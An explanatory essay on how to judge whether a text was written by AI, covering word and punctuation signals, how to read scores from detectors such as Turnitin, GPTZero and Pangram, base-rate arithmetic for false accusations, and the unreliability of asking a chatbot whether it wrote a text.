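A common word is weak evidence of whether one text is AI-written. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that a model had helped with 68 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, and with some part of 89 per cent of full papers. Half of that month's abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 per cent. Out of 1,000 abstracts, then, 680 were AI-assisted and 320 were not. At the expected rate, about 106 of the 320 would contain "these", so the other 394 of the 500 abstracts with the word must have been AI-assisted. The rise in "these" is unmistakable across a million papers, but finding it in a single abstract only raises the chance that the abstract was AI-assisted from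 68 to 79 per cent. An abstract without the word still had a 57 per cent chance.

Rarer words can be much stronger evidence. If AI caused the whole increase in "delves", then about 27 of every 28 biomedical abstracts with the word in 2024 would not have contained it without AI. But most AI-assisted abstracts did not contain the word, and the ratio applies only to biomedical abstracts from 2024, not to school essays or cover letters. When expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues mistook a human-written article for AI writing, it was often because the article contained a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

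The words people treat as signs of AI writing also go out of date. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly named them as signs of AI use. People who use chatbots can delete a notorious word, and companies can change how their models write. People who do not use chatbots may pick up the style from what they read. Holzwarth and colleagues think some writers copy AI vocabulary while others deliberately avoid it, and say it is unclear which effect is stronger.

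An em dash is weak evidence that a text is AI-written. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) explains that most keyboards have no key for it, so people have to go to some trouble to type one, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), Czuma counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. The share with at least one unspaced em dash between words rose from about 13 per cent in 2021–2023 to 24.8 per cent in 2025. Even if AI caused the whole increase, about half of the 2025 releases with an em dash would have had one anyway. Czuma calls the result exploratory because one of the planned checks failed, and notes that new staff after the 2024 election may have contributed to the increase. He also warns against using em dashes to judge individual releases.

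Some AI models use far more em dashes than others. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models under instructions to avoid formatting such as headings and bold type. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the expert readers counted dashes as a sign of a human author because the AI articles they had seen tended not to use them. A reader who learned from one model what dashes indicate could draw the opposite of the right conclusion about text from another.

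The expert readers also mentioned lists of exactly three items. Schools and speechwriting guides recommend this pattern, so careful human writers use it too.

### Accusations in book reviews

Readers also act on such signs outside experiments, where they rarely find out whether they were right. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. A language model rated how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. It picked out 38 reviews (4.4 per cent), and Dibia checked them all and found that two did not mention AI authorship.

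The other 36 reviews give some idea of what people treat as evidence. Eight mainly cited the style, seven complained that the content was shallow, and seven gave no reason. Only seven mainly cited something another person could check, such as an author who did not seem to exist or AI-made pictures in a colouring book. One reviewer suspected a popular book about AI partly because of its em dashes and "three point sentences". Some reviewers took clumsy grammar as a sign of AI, although the expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues associated AI with flawless grammar. Another reviewer wrote that a computer security guide was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language", any of which could explain bad prose.

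Two of the accusations were certainly wrong, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia calls such cases ambient suspicion, in which "AI-generated" has become a way of calling a book formulaic. He contrasts this with corroborated suspicion, where several reviewers of the same book independently point to concrete evidence.

A book's subject also seems to affect whether readers suspect AI. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0 per cent blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4 per cent when it was about gardening, self-help or American history. More of the books about AI may be AI-written, particularly the self-published ones, or the subject may make readers think of AI. Dibia could not separate the two explanations, because nobody knows for certain how most of these books were written. The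 sample also consists of the most visible critical reviews, so it does not show how often readers in general suspect AI.

### How to test one's own accuracy

Unlike Amazon's reviewers, a teacher, editor or recruiter can check their judgement by testing themselves on the kind of text they usually judge, using examples whose authors are known. For the human half, work from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is the safest choice. A teacher could use old essays on a similar assignment, with names removed, and should include weak writers and people writing in a second language. For the AI half, several current chatbots can answer the same assignment, sometimes with plain instructions and sometimes with a request to sound like a student. A third set of human texts edited by a chatbot will show how the reader treats AI-assisted work, but it needs a separate score because "human"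 and "AI" are both partly right.

A colleague should mix the texts, remove dates and formatting, and keep the answer key. It also helps if the reader does not know how many are AI-written. For each text, the reader writes down a verdict, a confidence rating and the main reason before moving on. Sessions should be short. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but declined after about 30, as readers tired and became more likely to call any text fake.

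The score needs both a false positive rate and a detection rate, because a reader who flags everything will catch every AI text. A small test can make a reader look more accurate than they are. Someone who flags none of 20 human texts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 14 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval), and it takes about 60 human texts without a mistake to lower that limit to 5 per cent. The reader should also check whether their most confident verdicts were more accurate than the others, because if they were not, confidence is no reason to act on a verdict.

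After seeing the answers, the reader can drop the reasons that led to false accusations and try again with new texts. The second score is more reliable, but only until the next generation of models comes out.

The base rate matters for a human reader as much as for a detector. The expert readers in the first test caught about 93 per cent of AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of human ones. If 10 essays in 100 were AI-written, a teacher who was as accurate would suspect about nine of the AI essays and four of the human ones, so almost a third of the suspicions would be wrong. A teacher who was only as accurate as the readers who did not write with chatbots would suspect about six of the AI essays and 47 of the human ones.

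Suspecting that a text is AI-written is a good reason to look for evidence that another person can verify. The reader can open the references, search for the quotations, check the facts, or ask the writer how the text came about and listen with an open mind. A second reader can help if nobody has told them which text is in doubt or why. Suspicion alone does not justify a lower mark or a public accusation, and it is weak evidence in a misconduct hearing and a poor reason to reject a job application. If the checks find nothing, the fair course is to judge the text on its quality, so shallow or careless writing can still lose marks.

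## Reading an AI detector's score

People who use detection software don't have to judge a text by its style, but they still have to interpret the software's score. They commonly believe either that the score is the chance that the writer cheated, so a student whose essay scores 80 per cent is very probably guilty, or that detectors do not work, so the score means nothing. Each belief has some support. In recent tests, the best products almost never flagged text that a person had written unaided, but some others flagged almost everything. Even the best products often flag people who wrote a text themselves and then asked a chatbot to improve the wording.

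### What the percentage stands for

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines the percentage on a Turnitin report as the share of "qualifying text" that the software classifies as likely to be AI-generated. Qualifying text means sentences in the paragraphs of a longer piece of prose. If half of a 2,000-word report consists of tables and bullet points, a score of 40 per cent therefore refers to about 400 words, not 800. The software needs at least 300 words of prose. Since July 2024, results from 1 to 19 per cent have appeared as an asterisk, which marks low scores as unreliable, instead of a number.

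GPTZero classifies a whole document as AI, human or mixed, and its percentage is the software's confidence in that classification. On a help page updated in October 2026, GPTZero warns that "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote every sentence. In an example from GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results*, an article written by a person and polished by ChatGPT got 4 per cent for AI, 57 for mixed and 39 for human. The "mixed" verdict was correct, but someone who noticed only the 4 per cent might conclude that AI had written one sentence in 25. The highlighting can mislead too, because GPTZero marks in yellow the sentences that pushed the result towards AI, whether or not AI wrote them.

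Pangram's headline percentage, like Turnitin's, is the share of a text that the software flags as written by a model. Pangram also divides the text into sections and gives each one a label and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Many people mistake the headline percentage for the confidence level, as the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. Pangram supplies a separate score from 0 to 1 to other software. According to Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, a score of 0.6 means "moderately AI-assisted", so it is not a probability.

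| Report | What "80% AI" means |
|---|---|
| Turnitin | About 80 per cent of the qualifying prose looks AI-generated |
| GPTZero | The software is 80 per cent confident that AI wrote the whole document |
| Pangram | About 80 per cent of the text looks AI-generated |

Of these figures, GPTZero's comes closest to the chance that AI wrote the text. Ideally, GPTZero explains, a score of 79 per cent would mean that the detector is right about 79 per cent of the time on documents with similar scores. Statisticians call this calibration, and it holds only for the mix of documents used to check it. None of the figures is the chance that the writer cheated, which also depends on what the rules allowed.

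Suppose a company tests its detector on a collection that is half AI-written and finds that nine in ten of the documents scoring 90 per cent are AI-written. An AI-written document is therefore nine times as likely as a human-written one to get that score. But in a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, there are nine human-written essays for every AI-written one, so only half the essays scoring 90 per cent would be AI-written.

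### How often a flag is right

The same problem affects simple flags. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written essays and catches 90 per cent of AI-written ones, and a university runs 1,000 essays through it. If 100 of them are AI-written, the detector flags 90 of those and about nine of the 900 human ones, so about 91 per cent of its flags are right. If only ten are AI-written, the detector, with the same error rates, flags nine of those and about ten of the 990 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

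In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

Share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Heads we win, tails you lose* to argue against using detectors in education. They add a cohort with 300 AI-written essays, in which 97.5 per cent of flags are right. The *Advisory* (2026) from Mount Royal University in Canada recommends that instructors avoid detectors. It sums up the result by stating that the share of flags that are right ranges from below 50 to above 95 per cent, depending on how many students used AI.

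The false positive rate matters just as much. This table gives the share of flags that are right when the detection rate is 90 per cent:

| False positive rate | 1% of essays AI-written | 10% AI-written | 30% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 67% | 89% |

With a 1 per cent false positive rate, a flag is 99 per cent likely to be right only if about 52 per cent of the essays are AI-written. But it is more likely to be right than wrong once that share exceeds about 1.1 per cent.

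Bassett and colleagues object that nobody knows the base rate in a real class, but Turnitin's results give some clues. Turnitin (2026) reports that 14.8 per cent of the English-language submissions it checked between October 2025 and February 2026 scored 80 per cent or more, up from 3.3 per cent in mid-2023. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) gives a figure of 19.4 per cent for American higher education, double the rate in Britain and Australia. These figures include the detector's mistakes, and one class may be very different from the average.

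A school can also use the number of flags to judge how reliable they are, without guessing how many students use AI. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector will wrongly flag at most about ten essays in 1,000. If it flags 150, at least 93 per cent of the flags should be right. If it flags only 15, most of them could be wrong. This works only if the false positive rate holds for these particular students. If the rate is actually 5 per cent, up to 50 of the 150 flags could be wrong.

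### The same writer, checked again and again

Someone looking at a flagged essay needs to know what share of flagged writers are innocent, which can't be worked out from the false positive rate alone. In the example with ten AI-written essays, the detector flags 1 per cent of innocent writers, but 52 per cent of the writers it flags are innocent. Many arguments about detectors confuse these two figures, with vendors quoting the first and critics quoting the second.

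An honest student's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once also grows with each essay. If a student hands in 20 essays over a degree, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the chance per essay is 0.1 per cent, the overall chance is about 2 per cent.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a detector responds to style and a writer's style carries over from one essay to the next. If 500 honest students write 20 essays each, a 1 per cent rate produces about 100 wrong flags. If these fall at random, about 90 students will receive at least one, and hardly anyone will receive several. But the overall rate would also be 1 per cent if the detector flagged half of the essays by ten students and none by the other 490. Each of those ten would receive about ten wrong flags, and a teacher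 would probably regard the second or third as confirmation of the first. Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, unless someone has checked the detector on work the student certainly wrote alone.

Published error rates seldom show how mistakes are distributed among writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) is an exception. It reports how many applicants to an American master's programme in public policy had at least one of their roughly five essays flagged by a detector. Among those who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero flagged 0.8 per cent of applicants and Pangram 0.3 per cent.

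### What recent tests have found

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, also provides some of the strongest evidence for taking a flag seriously. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages written before 2020, from novels, news, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write a matching version of each. With the threshold at the midpoint of the scale, Pangram missed 1 to 3 per cent of the AI versions, depending on the model, and GPTZero missed 0.3 to 3 per cent.

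The research group Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, all from before 2022. It produced its AI passages by simply asking newer models for a text on a given topic, and three commercial detectors missed at most two of the 297. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) included 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period when they assumed there was almost no AI text.

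| Test | Human-written texts | Product | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, September 2025 | 1,992 passages | Pangram | 0% |
| | | Originality.ai | 0.1% |
| | | GPTZero | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI, versions of June 2026 | 495 passages | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 |
| | | GPTZero | 0 |
| | | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | 19 (3.8%) |
| Karr and colleagues, August 2026 | 306 abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | 0 |
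| | | GPTZero | 0 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, October 2026 | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 (0.01%) |

In November 2026 Desai and colleagues reported that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the human-written documents in their tests and caught 96.7 per cent of the fully AI-written ones.

A detector with a zero in the table may still make errors. One that flagged none of 306 abstracts could have a true error rate of up to about 1 per cent. Epoch AI points out that its passages are not fully independent, since each author contributed five, and 16 of Originality.ai's 19 errors were in fiction. The table includes no ordinary schoolwork. The results also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder, Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until 30 September 2026, so most published tests of Pangram describe a version that its customers no longer use.

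Good results for a few detectors don't show that the others work. Jabarian and Imas also tested a free detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, and at the same midpoint threshold it flagged 95 per cent of the human passages as AI-written. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that, in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, some detectors recognised all the human writing and others failed on every text. Someone who has only used a free online detector may have good reason to believe that detectors do not work.

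The same threshold can also have different effects in different products. At the midpoint, Originality.ai wrongly flagged almost nobody but missed 37 per cent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed 2 per cent. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an organisation first decide what false positive rate it can accept, which they call a policy cap, then use texts of known origin to find the threshold that meets it in each product. This takes more work than accepting a vendor's default, but it makes somebody responsible for the number of false accusations.

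A detector's false positive rate also depends on which results the user counts as flags. Isley and colleagues counted only essays that Pangram labelled "AI" or that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence. When they also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts, its false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A teacher who treats "mixed" as weaker evidence of guilt therefore cannot rely on the low published rates.

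### When a person and a model both worked on the text

The tests above used texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but Karr and colleagues also examined cases in between. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to improve the prose of each abstract and make it sound more human, with no other information about the research. The ideas and findings were still the original researchers'. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent, respectively.

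These flags are correct as evidence that a model worked on the wording, but not as evidence that the writer didn't do the thinking. Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing. But they asked for a general rewrite with at least some changes, which goes further than correcting grammar, so their results do not show what happens to a student who only fixes verb endings. Pangram has tried to distinguish degrees of AI help. Since version 3.0, according to Pangram (2025), it has sorted text into fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Those labels still describe only the text, not whether the assistance was allowed.

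Both detectors in the study by Karr and colleagues also missed most of the AI text that the researchers had disguised, so a low score does not show that a person wrote the text.

The unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how their authors wrote them. Pangram flagged 15 per cent of them and GPTZero 9 per cent, and the rates varied widely by discipline:

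| Discipline | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and Karr and colleagues see the gap between subjects as a sign that the detectors' errors follow a pattern. This explanation is incomplete, because none of the 152 theology and political science abstracts in their sample from 2013 to 2015 were flagged. If the usual prose of those subjects were enough to trigger a flag, some of them should have been. The study cannot show whether theologians and political scientists now use AI more than chemists do or their unaided writing has come to resemble AI text.

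The percentage is least reliable for texts that mix human and AI writing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also runs an AI company, submitted 81 essays to Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human ones. When AI had written between 15 and 40 per cent of the words, the score was often too high, and when AI had written between 70 and 100 per cent, it was consistently too low. Turnitin replied that scores did rise with the amount of AI text, and that a small set of artificially mixed essays may not be representative of real student work. Either way, the score is not precise enough to support a rule that treats 35 per cent as acceptable and 45 per cent as misconduct.

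### Writers working in a second language

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair is a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, in which seven early products wrongly flagged most of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Commercial detectors have done much better in newer tests. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English proficiency test. This is good evidence because the essays were real and many of the writers were using a second language, but they were applying to a competitive master's programme and probably write better English than many first-year students.

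Masrour and colleagues, who work for Pangram, report that version 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays from the 2023 test. This result is less informative than it looks, because with so few essays the true rate could still be about 3 per cent and, as they warn, a developer can easily train a detector on public test sets. They also report a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent for human academic writing put through Google Translate, compared with 0.02 per cent for academic writing in English. Both rates are very low, but the rate for translated writing is based on 600 texts and probably represents a single mistake.

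According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported after the 2023 test that its detector wrongly flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native ones only in texts below its 300-word minimum. A teacher who pastes a 150-word answer into another detector may therefore be checking a text in the length range where Turnitin found this bias.

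Free research detectors remain a serious risk for non-native English speakers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained academic manuscripts by such writers from a professional editing service, along with the versions its human editors had corrected. They ran 13 publicly available detectors, at their standard settings, on the documents from before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with six detectors flagging more than 85 per cent of the manuscripts and four flagging fewer than 1 per cent.

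After editors corrected the manuscripts, one detector flagged 32 per cent of them, up from 25, while another flagged 8 per cent, down from 17. No AI had rewritten the text, since the company's rules allowed only automatic grammar checks. A writer who pays a person to polish their English may therefore become more or less likely to be suspected, depending on which detector the reader uses. The study did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram, so it does not show whether their scores shift in the same way.

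### One passage, two verdicts

In July 2026 deBoer wrote that a reader had accused him of using AI in a post from about a year earlier. The reader pointed to a section of about 300 words, which the detector Pangram rated 100 per cent AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer, who says he never uses AI to write or edit what he publishes, then entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100 per cent human-written, again with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, he could get ratings of 100 per cent human for those too.

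Nobody can verify how deBoer wrote the essay, which appeared long after ChatGPT. But at least one of the confident verdicts was wrong whether or not he was honest, because an entirely human-written text cannot contain a section that is entirely AI-written.

This is partly because Pangram classifies each segment of a longer document in the context of the rest. The 300 words were the same both times, but in the full essay they appeared with thousands of others that looked human. DeBoer found that he could use this effect on purpose. Pangram labeled AI text as human when he placed it inside his own writing, and it labeled his own writing as AI when he placed it inside AI text. Using context is reasonable, since most documents have one main author and a longer sample contains more evidence. But a score for part of a text and a score for the whole can measure different things, and the label "high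 confidence" doesn't show this.

A detector's score is less reliable for a short passage because, with fewer words, chance features of the style count for more. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero wrongly flagged 3 per cent of human product reviews shorter than 50 words and Pangram 1.9 per cent, well above their rates for the whole collection. Pangram gives its resolution as about 75 words, so a score is weak evidence about a single sentence.

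Testing a text passage by passage makes a false flag more likely, even with a very good detector. An essay of 5,000 words contains about 16 passages of 300 words. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, about one such essay in seven would contain at least one flagged passage. Someone who tests a prolific writer's work this way will eventually find one. The fairest procedure is to submit the whole text once, without its reference list and other non-prose, and to report that result even if an excerpt would look worse.

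### Whether a second detector helps

Many people who doubt a score try another detector. Bassett and colleagues compare this to asking several phrenologists for a diagnosis, since detectors that share a flaw will agree for the wrong reason. The seven detectors in the 2023 test agreed in this way on 18 essays.

A second detector helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human essays and their errors are independent, both will flag only one human essay in 10,000. If the same style misleads both, the rate could be as high as one in 100. An open detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* wrongly flagged 1,593 web pages from the control period, and Pangram 4 flagged none of them. So the comparison with phrenologists goes too far, although this pair combined a weak detector with a much stronger one.

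Even two good commercial detectors agree only moderately. Karr and colleagues compared Pangram and GPTZero using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.50 for the older abstracts and their AI versions, and 0.54 for the newer ones. Much of the disagreement came from AI-edited text, which GPTZero flagged far less often. A second detector that returns "human" may therefore just be less sensitive to AI editing, so its result does not clear the writer.

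Users can also fool themselves by running a text through several detectors and keeping the worst score. If five detectors each have an independent 1 per cent false positive rate, the chance that at least one flags a human essay is almost 5 per cent. Anyone who wants a second opinion should decide in advance which detector to use and how to interpret a disagreement.

### The missing ground truth

Bassett and colleagues argue that in a real case of suspected AI use, no outside evidence can conclusively confirm whether a text flagged by a detector was AI-generated. Spam filters and medical tests also make mistakes, but people can check many of their results independently. Developers measure detectors' accuracy on texts of known origin, but those are mostly old. Turnitin, for example, tested its detector on 700,000 papers submitted before 2019. Students today read a great deal of AI text and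 may have picked up its style, so a low error rate on old essays might not apply to them.

Old texts can still be used to answer an important part of the objection, because people are known to have written a large number of them. If detectors mostly responded to formal or careful writing, they would flag many old abstracts and admissions essays, but the best products flag hardly any. The evidence from Isley and colleagues is particularly relevant because the essays they studied came from the same programme and answered largely the same questions every year. The share of applicants with a flagged essay was close to zero before ChatGPT and reached 56 per cent in 2025. A gradual change in human style could hardly explain such a steep rise within three years.

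It could explain some of it, however, and old texts cannot show how much. A school could find out by running the detector on essays that its current students write under supervision, without AI. If the false positive rate is as low as on old essays, there is little reason to worry about changing style. This takes a large sample, because even 300 supervised essays with no flags would only show that the rate is probably below 1 per cent.

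Bassett and colleagues go further and claim that no combination of detector scores, stylistic signs and similar indicators can ever make AI use more likely than not. Their arithmetic does not support this. In their example, 90.9 per cent of flags are right when one essay in ten is AI-written, and most flags would be wrong only if fewer than about one essay in 90 were. Their argument is stronger on other points. Knowing that nine flags in ten are right does not help to identify the wrongly flagged student, who cannot inspect or refute the reasoning behind the score. And a correct flag shows only that a model probably worked on the text, which may not have been against the rules. The weight a score should have in a misconduct hearing or a newsroom depends on these problems as much as on the detector's accuracy.

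### What to ask before using a score

Interpreting a score starts with knowing which product and version produced it, and whether anyone other than the vendor has tested that version on similar writing. Test results for Pangram 4 do not apply to a free website's detector, and results for research abstracts may not apply to fifteen-year-olds' homework. If no independent test exists, the false positive rate is unknown, even if the vendor advertises one.

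The next step is to check whether the number is a share of the text or a level of confidence, and whether the report also gives a "mixed" label or an asterisk. Other things to check are whether the user submitted the complete text and whether it was long enough. Masrour and colleagues warn that lists, technical instructions, tables of contents, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations are more likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written, so a lab report or a form letter needs more caution than an essay.

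It also helps to know why someone checked the text. If the detector ran on every essay in a course, the number of flags gives a rough idea of how many are wrong. If a teacher checked only one student on a hunch, the result may be right, but the check was a real test only if a low score would have ended the suspicion.

The writer's situation can change what a correct flag means. A student who wrote in another language and used a translation tool, or who accepted an automatic rewrite of each paragraph, may get a high score without hiding anything. The person who set the task should therefore be able to say which kinds of help were allowed and whether the writer knew this before starting.

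Finally, how accurate a detector needs to be depends on what happens after it flags an essay. A false flag that leads to a friendly conversation about drafts does little harm, and a 1 per cent false positive rate may be good enough for that. If every flag starts a disciplinary case, the same rate produces about 100 false accusations for every 10,000 honest essays. Both Turnitin and GPTZero tell customers not to use a result as the only basis for punishing a student. Before acting on a score, the reader should have at least one other piece of evidence that does not come from a detector and that the writer can examine and respond to.

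## Asking a chatbot what it wrote or why

Some people ask the chatbot itself instead of using a detector. A teacher pastes in an essay and types "Did you write this?", or a reporter asks a chatbot why it invented a quotation. Both assume that it remembers its work and can explain it, as a human colleague usually could. Conversation encourages this belief because a chatbot writes "I", apologises for mistakes and refers correctly to its earlier replies. Those replies are still in its context, but to the user this looks like memory.

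### What happens when someone pastes in an essay

Suppose a teacher opens a new chat, pastes in a student's essay and asks ChatGPT whether it wrote it. The model receives the essay, the question and the product's standing instructions. If the student used ChatGPT, that conversation is in the student's account, which the teacher's chat cannot search. Writing the essay would not have changed the model's weights either, so the model normally has no record to consult.

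A chatbot asked whether it wrote an essay generates its answer like any other text, and "yes" and "no" are both plausible. The answer depends on the essay's style, the wording of the question and, to some extent, chance, so asking again may produce the opposite answer. A reply that begins "Yes, I wrote this" will probably continue with reasons, and almost any essay contains something that can serve as one. Many current models work through the evidence before they answer, which can improve the verdict, but they are still judging the essay's style.

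Bassett and colleagues describe assessors who check a suspicion by asking a chatbot whether it wrote a passage, and warn that the model may confidently claim text it did not write.

### The Texas case of 2023

In May 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce pasted his students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He told the class in an email that ChatGPT "will tell me if the program generated the content", according to Gizmodo's *A Professor Flunks an Entire Class, Saying All the Students Used ChatGPT*. ChatGPT answered yes, and he accused the students, many of whom were about to graduate, of cheating.

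The headline was wrong about the outcome. Texas A&M University-Commerce said that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating because of the issue. Some students received a temporary "X", meaning incomplete, while the instructor looked into their work. By the time of the statement, several had been cleared, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course and several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

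The student's admission does little to support the method. If ChatGPT claimed to have written the whole class's work, as Gizmodo's account suggests, its answers could not distinguish the student who had used it from those who had not. The instructor may also have had other reasons for suspicion. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) cites a Reddit post saying that two students had admitted using ChatGPT earlier in the semester.

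### Chatbots as judges of style

Answering "Did you write this?" calls for a memory, whereas a model can try to judge whether an AI wrote a text from its style alone. Some models do this much better than others.

Karr and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, alongside two commercial detectors to assess whether abstracts were AI-written. It flagged 46.7 per cent of the abstracts written before chatbots, while the detectors flagged none of them. It also flagged 70.8 per cent of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, which may have been written with AI, and 64.9 per cent of the versions of the older abstracts that a model had rewritten or written from scratch. At these rates, if one text in ten is AI-written, a flagged text has only about a 13 per cent chance of being AI-written.

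The newest large models are far better at judging who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same long prompt, which asked them to list features of a text, quote examples and weigh the evidence before giving a verdict. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94 per cent of the time. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, performing about as well as the detector Pangram. Bassett and colleagues' view that asking a model provides no meaningful evidence is therefore too strong for these models.

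A teacher who types a short question into whatever chatbot is open is unlikely to get this accuracy. With the same prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a 2026 model, labelled about 14 per cent of a sample of texts written entirely by people as AI-written. Even the best models' accuracy fell to around 80 per cent when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose.

The literary magazine Granta tried the method in public in May 2026, after readers suspected that AI had written one of the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which it had published on its website. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), reported that the magazine had asked Claude, which concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but also pointed to passages that suggested a human author. Rausing acknowledged that the critique might itself reflect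 AI bias, and kept the stories online until the prize's organisers reached a conclusion. The author was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize.

Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early". They may be right about the method, but a model's average accuracy cannot show how one writer produced one story. Publishing the verdict also exposed the writer to an accusation he could not test.

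### Whether a model recognises its own writing

A model might still recognise its own style without remembering the text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then judged whether it had written each of the texts from all ten models. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90 per cent of the time, because nine texts in ten were not its own. The models averaged only 82.1 per cent on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the longer ones. Some, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, almost never claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half.

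When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94 per cent of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The reasons they gave suggest they associated good writing with famous names. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out, writing that "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real".

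That mistake happens because developers collect most of a model's training text before they release it, so the model has seen little or nothing about itself. The much stronger models in the study by Desai and colleagues have the same gap. Three of them named the right company for about 98 per cent of texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. But Claude Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually choosing an older model from the same company. A current chatbot may therefore be right that a text sounds like its maker's models and still have no basis for saying "I wrote this".

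St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognize their own writing largely because researchers asked the question in different ways. Models did better when they chose between two texts than when they judged a single one, which is the teacher's situation. They also tended to claim whichever text they considered better. When the other text came from a weaker model, they were nearly always right, but when it came from a stronger one, they did worse than chance because they claimed the stronger model's work. If they treat students' work the same way, they are more likely to falsely claim a good essay than a poor one.

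Quality doesn't fully explain the results, because most models still did slightly better than chance against opponents of about the same strength. They may have an internal signal that helps them recognize their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read different texts. Each of five models was least uncertain when reading its own text. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and strongest in the largest. However, a model won't necessarily use this difference when someone asks it who wrote an essay.

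### Asking a chatbot to explain itself

People also ask chatbots why they made a mistake, refused a request or chose one answer over another. Marketers, for example, ask how a chatbot decides which brands to recommend. The reply usually sounds sensible because the model was trained on many human explanations. It may cite a misread document or an outdated source, whether or not that happened.

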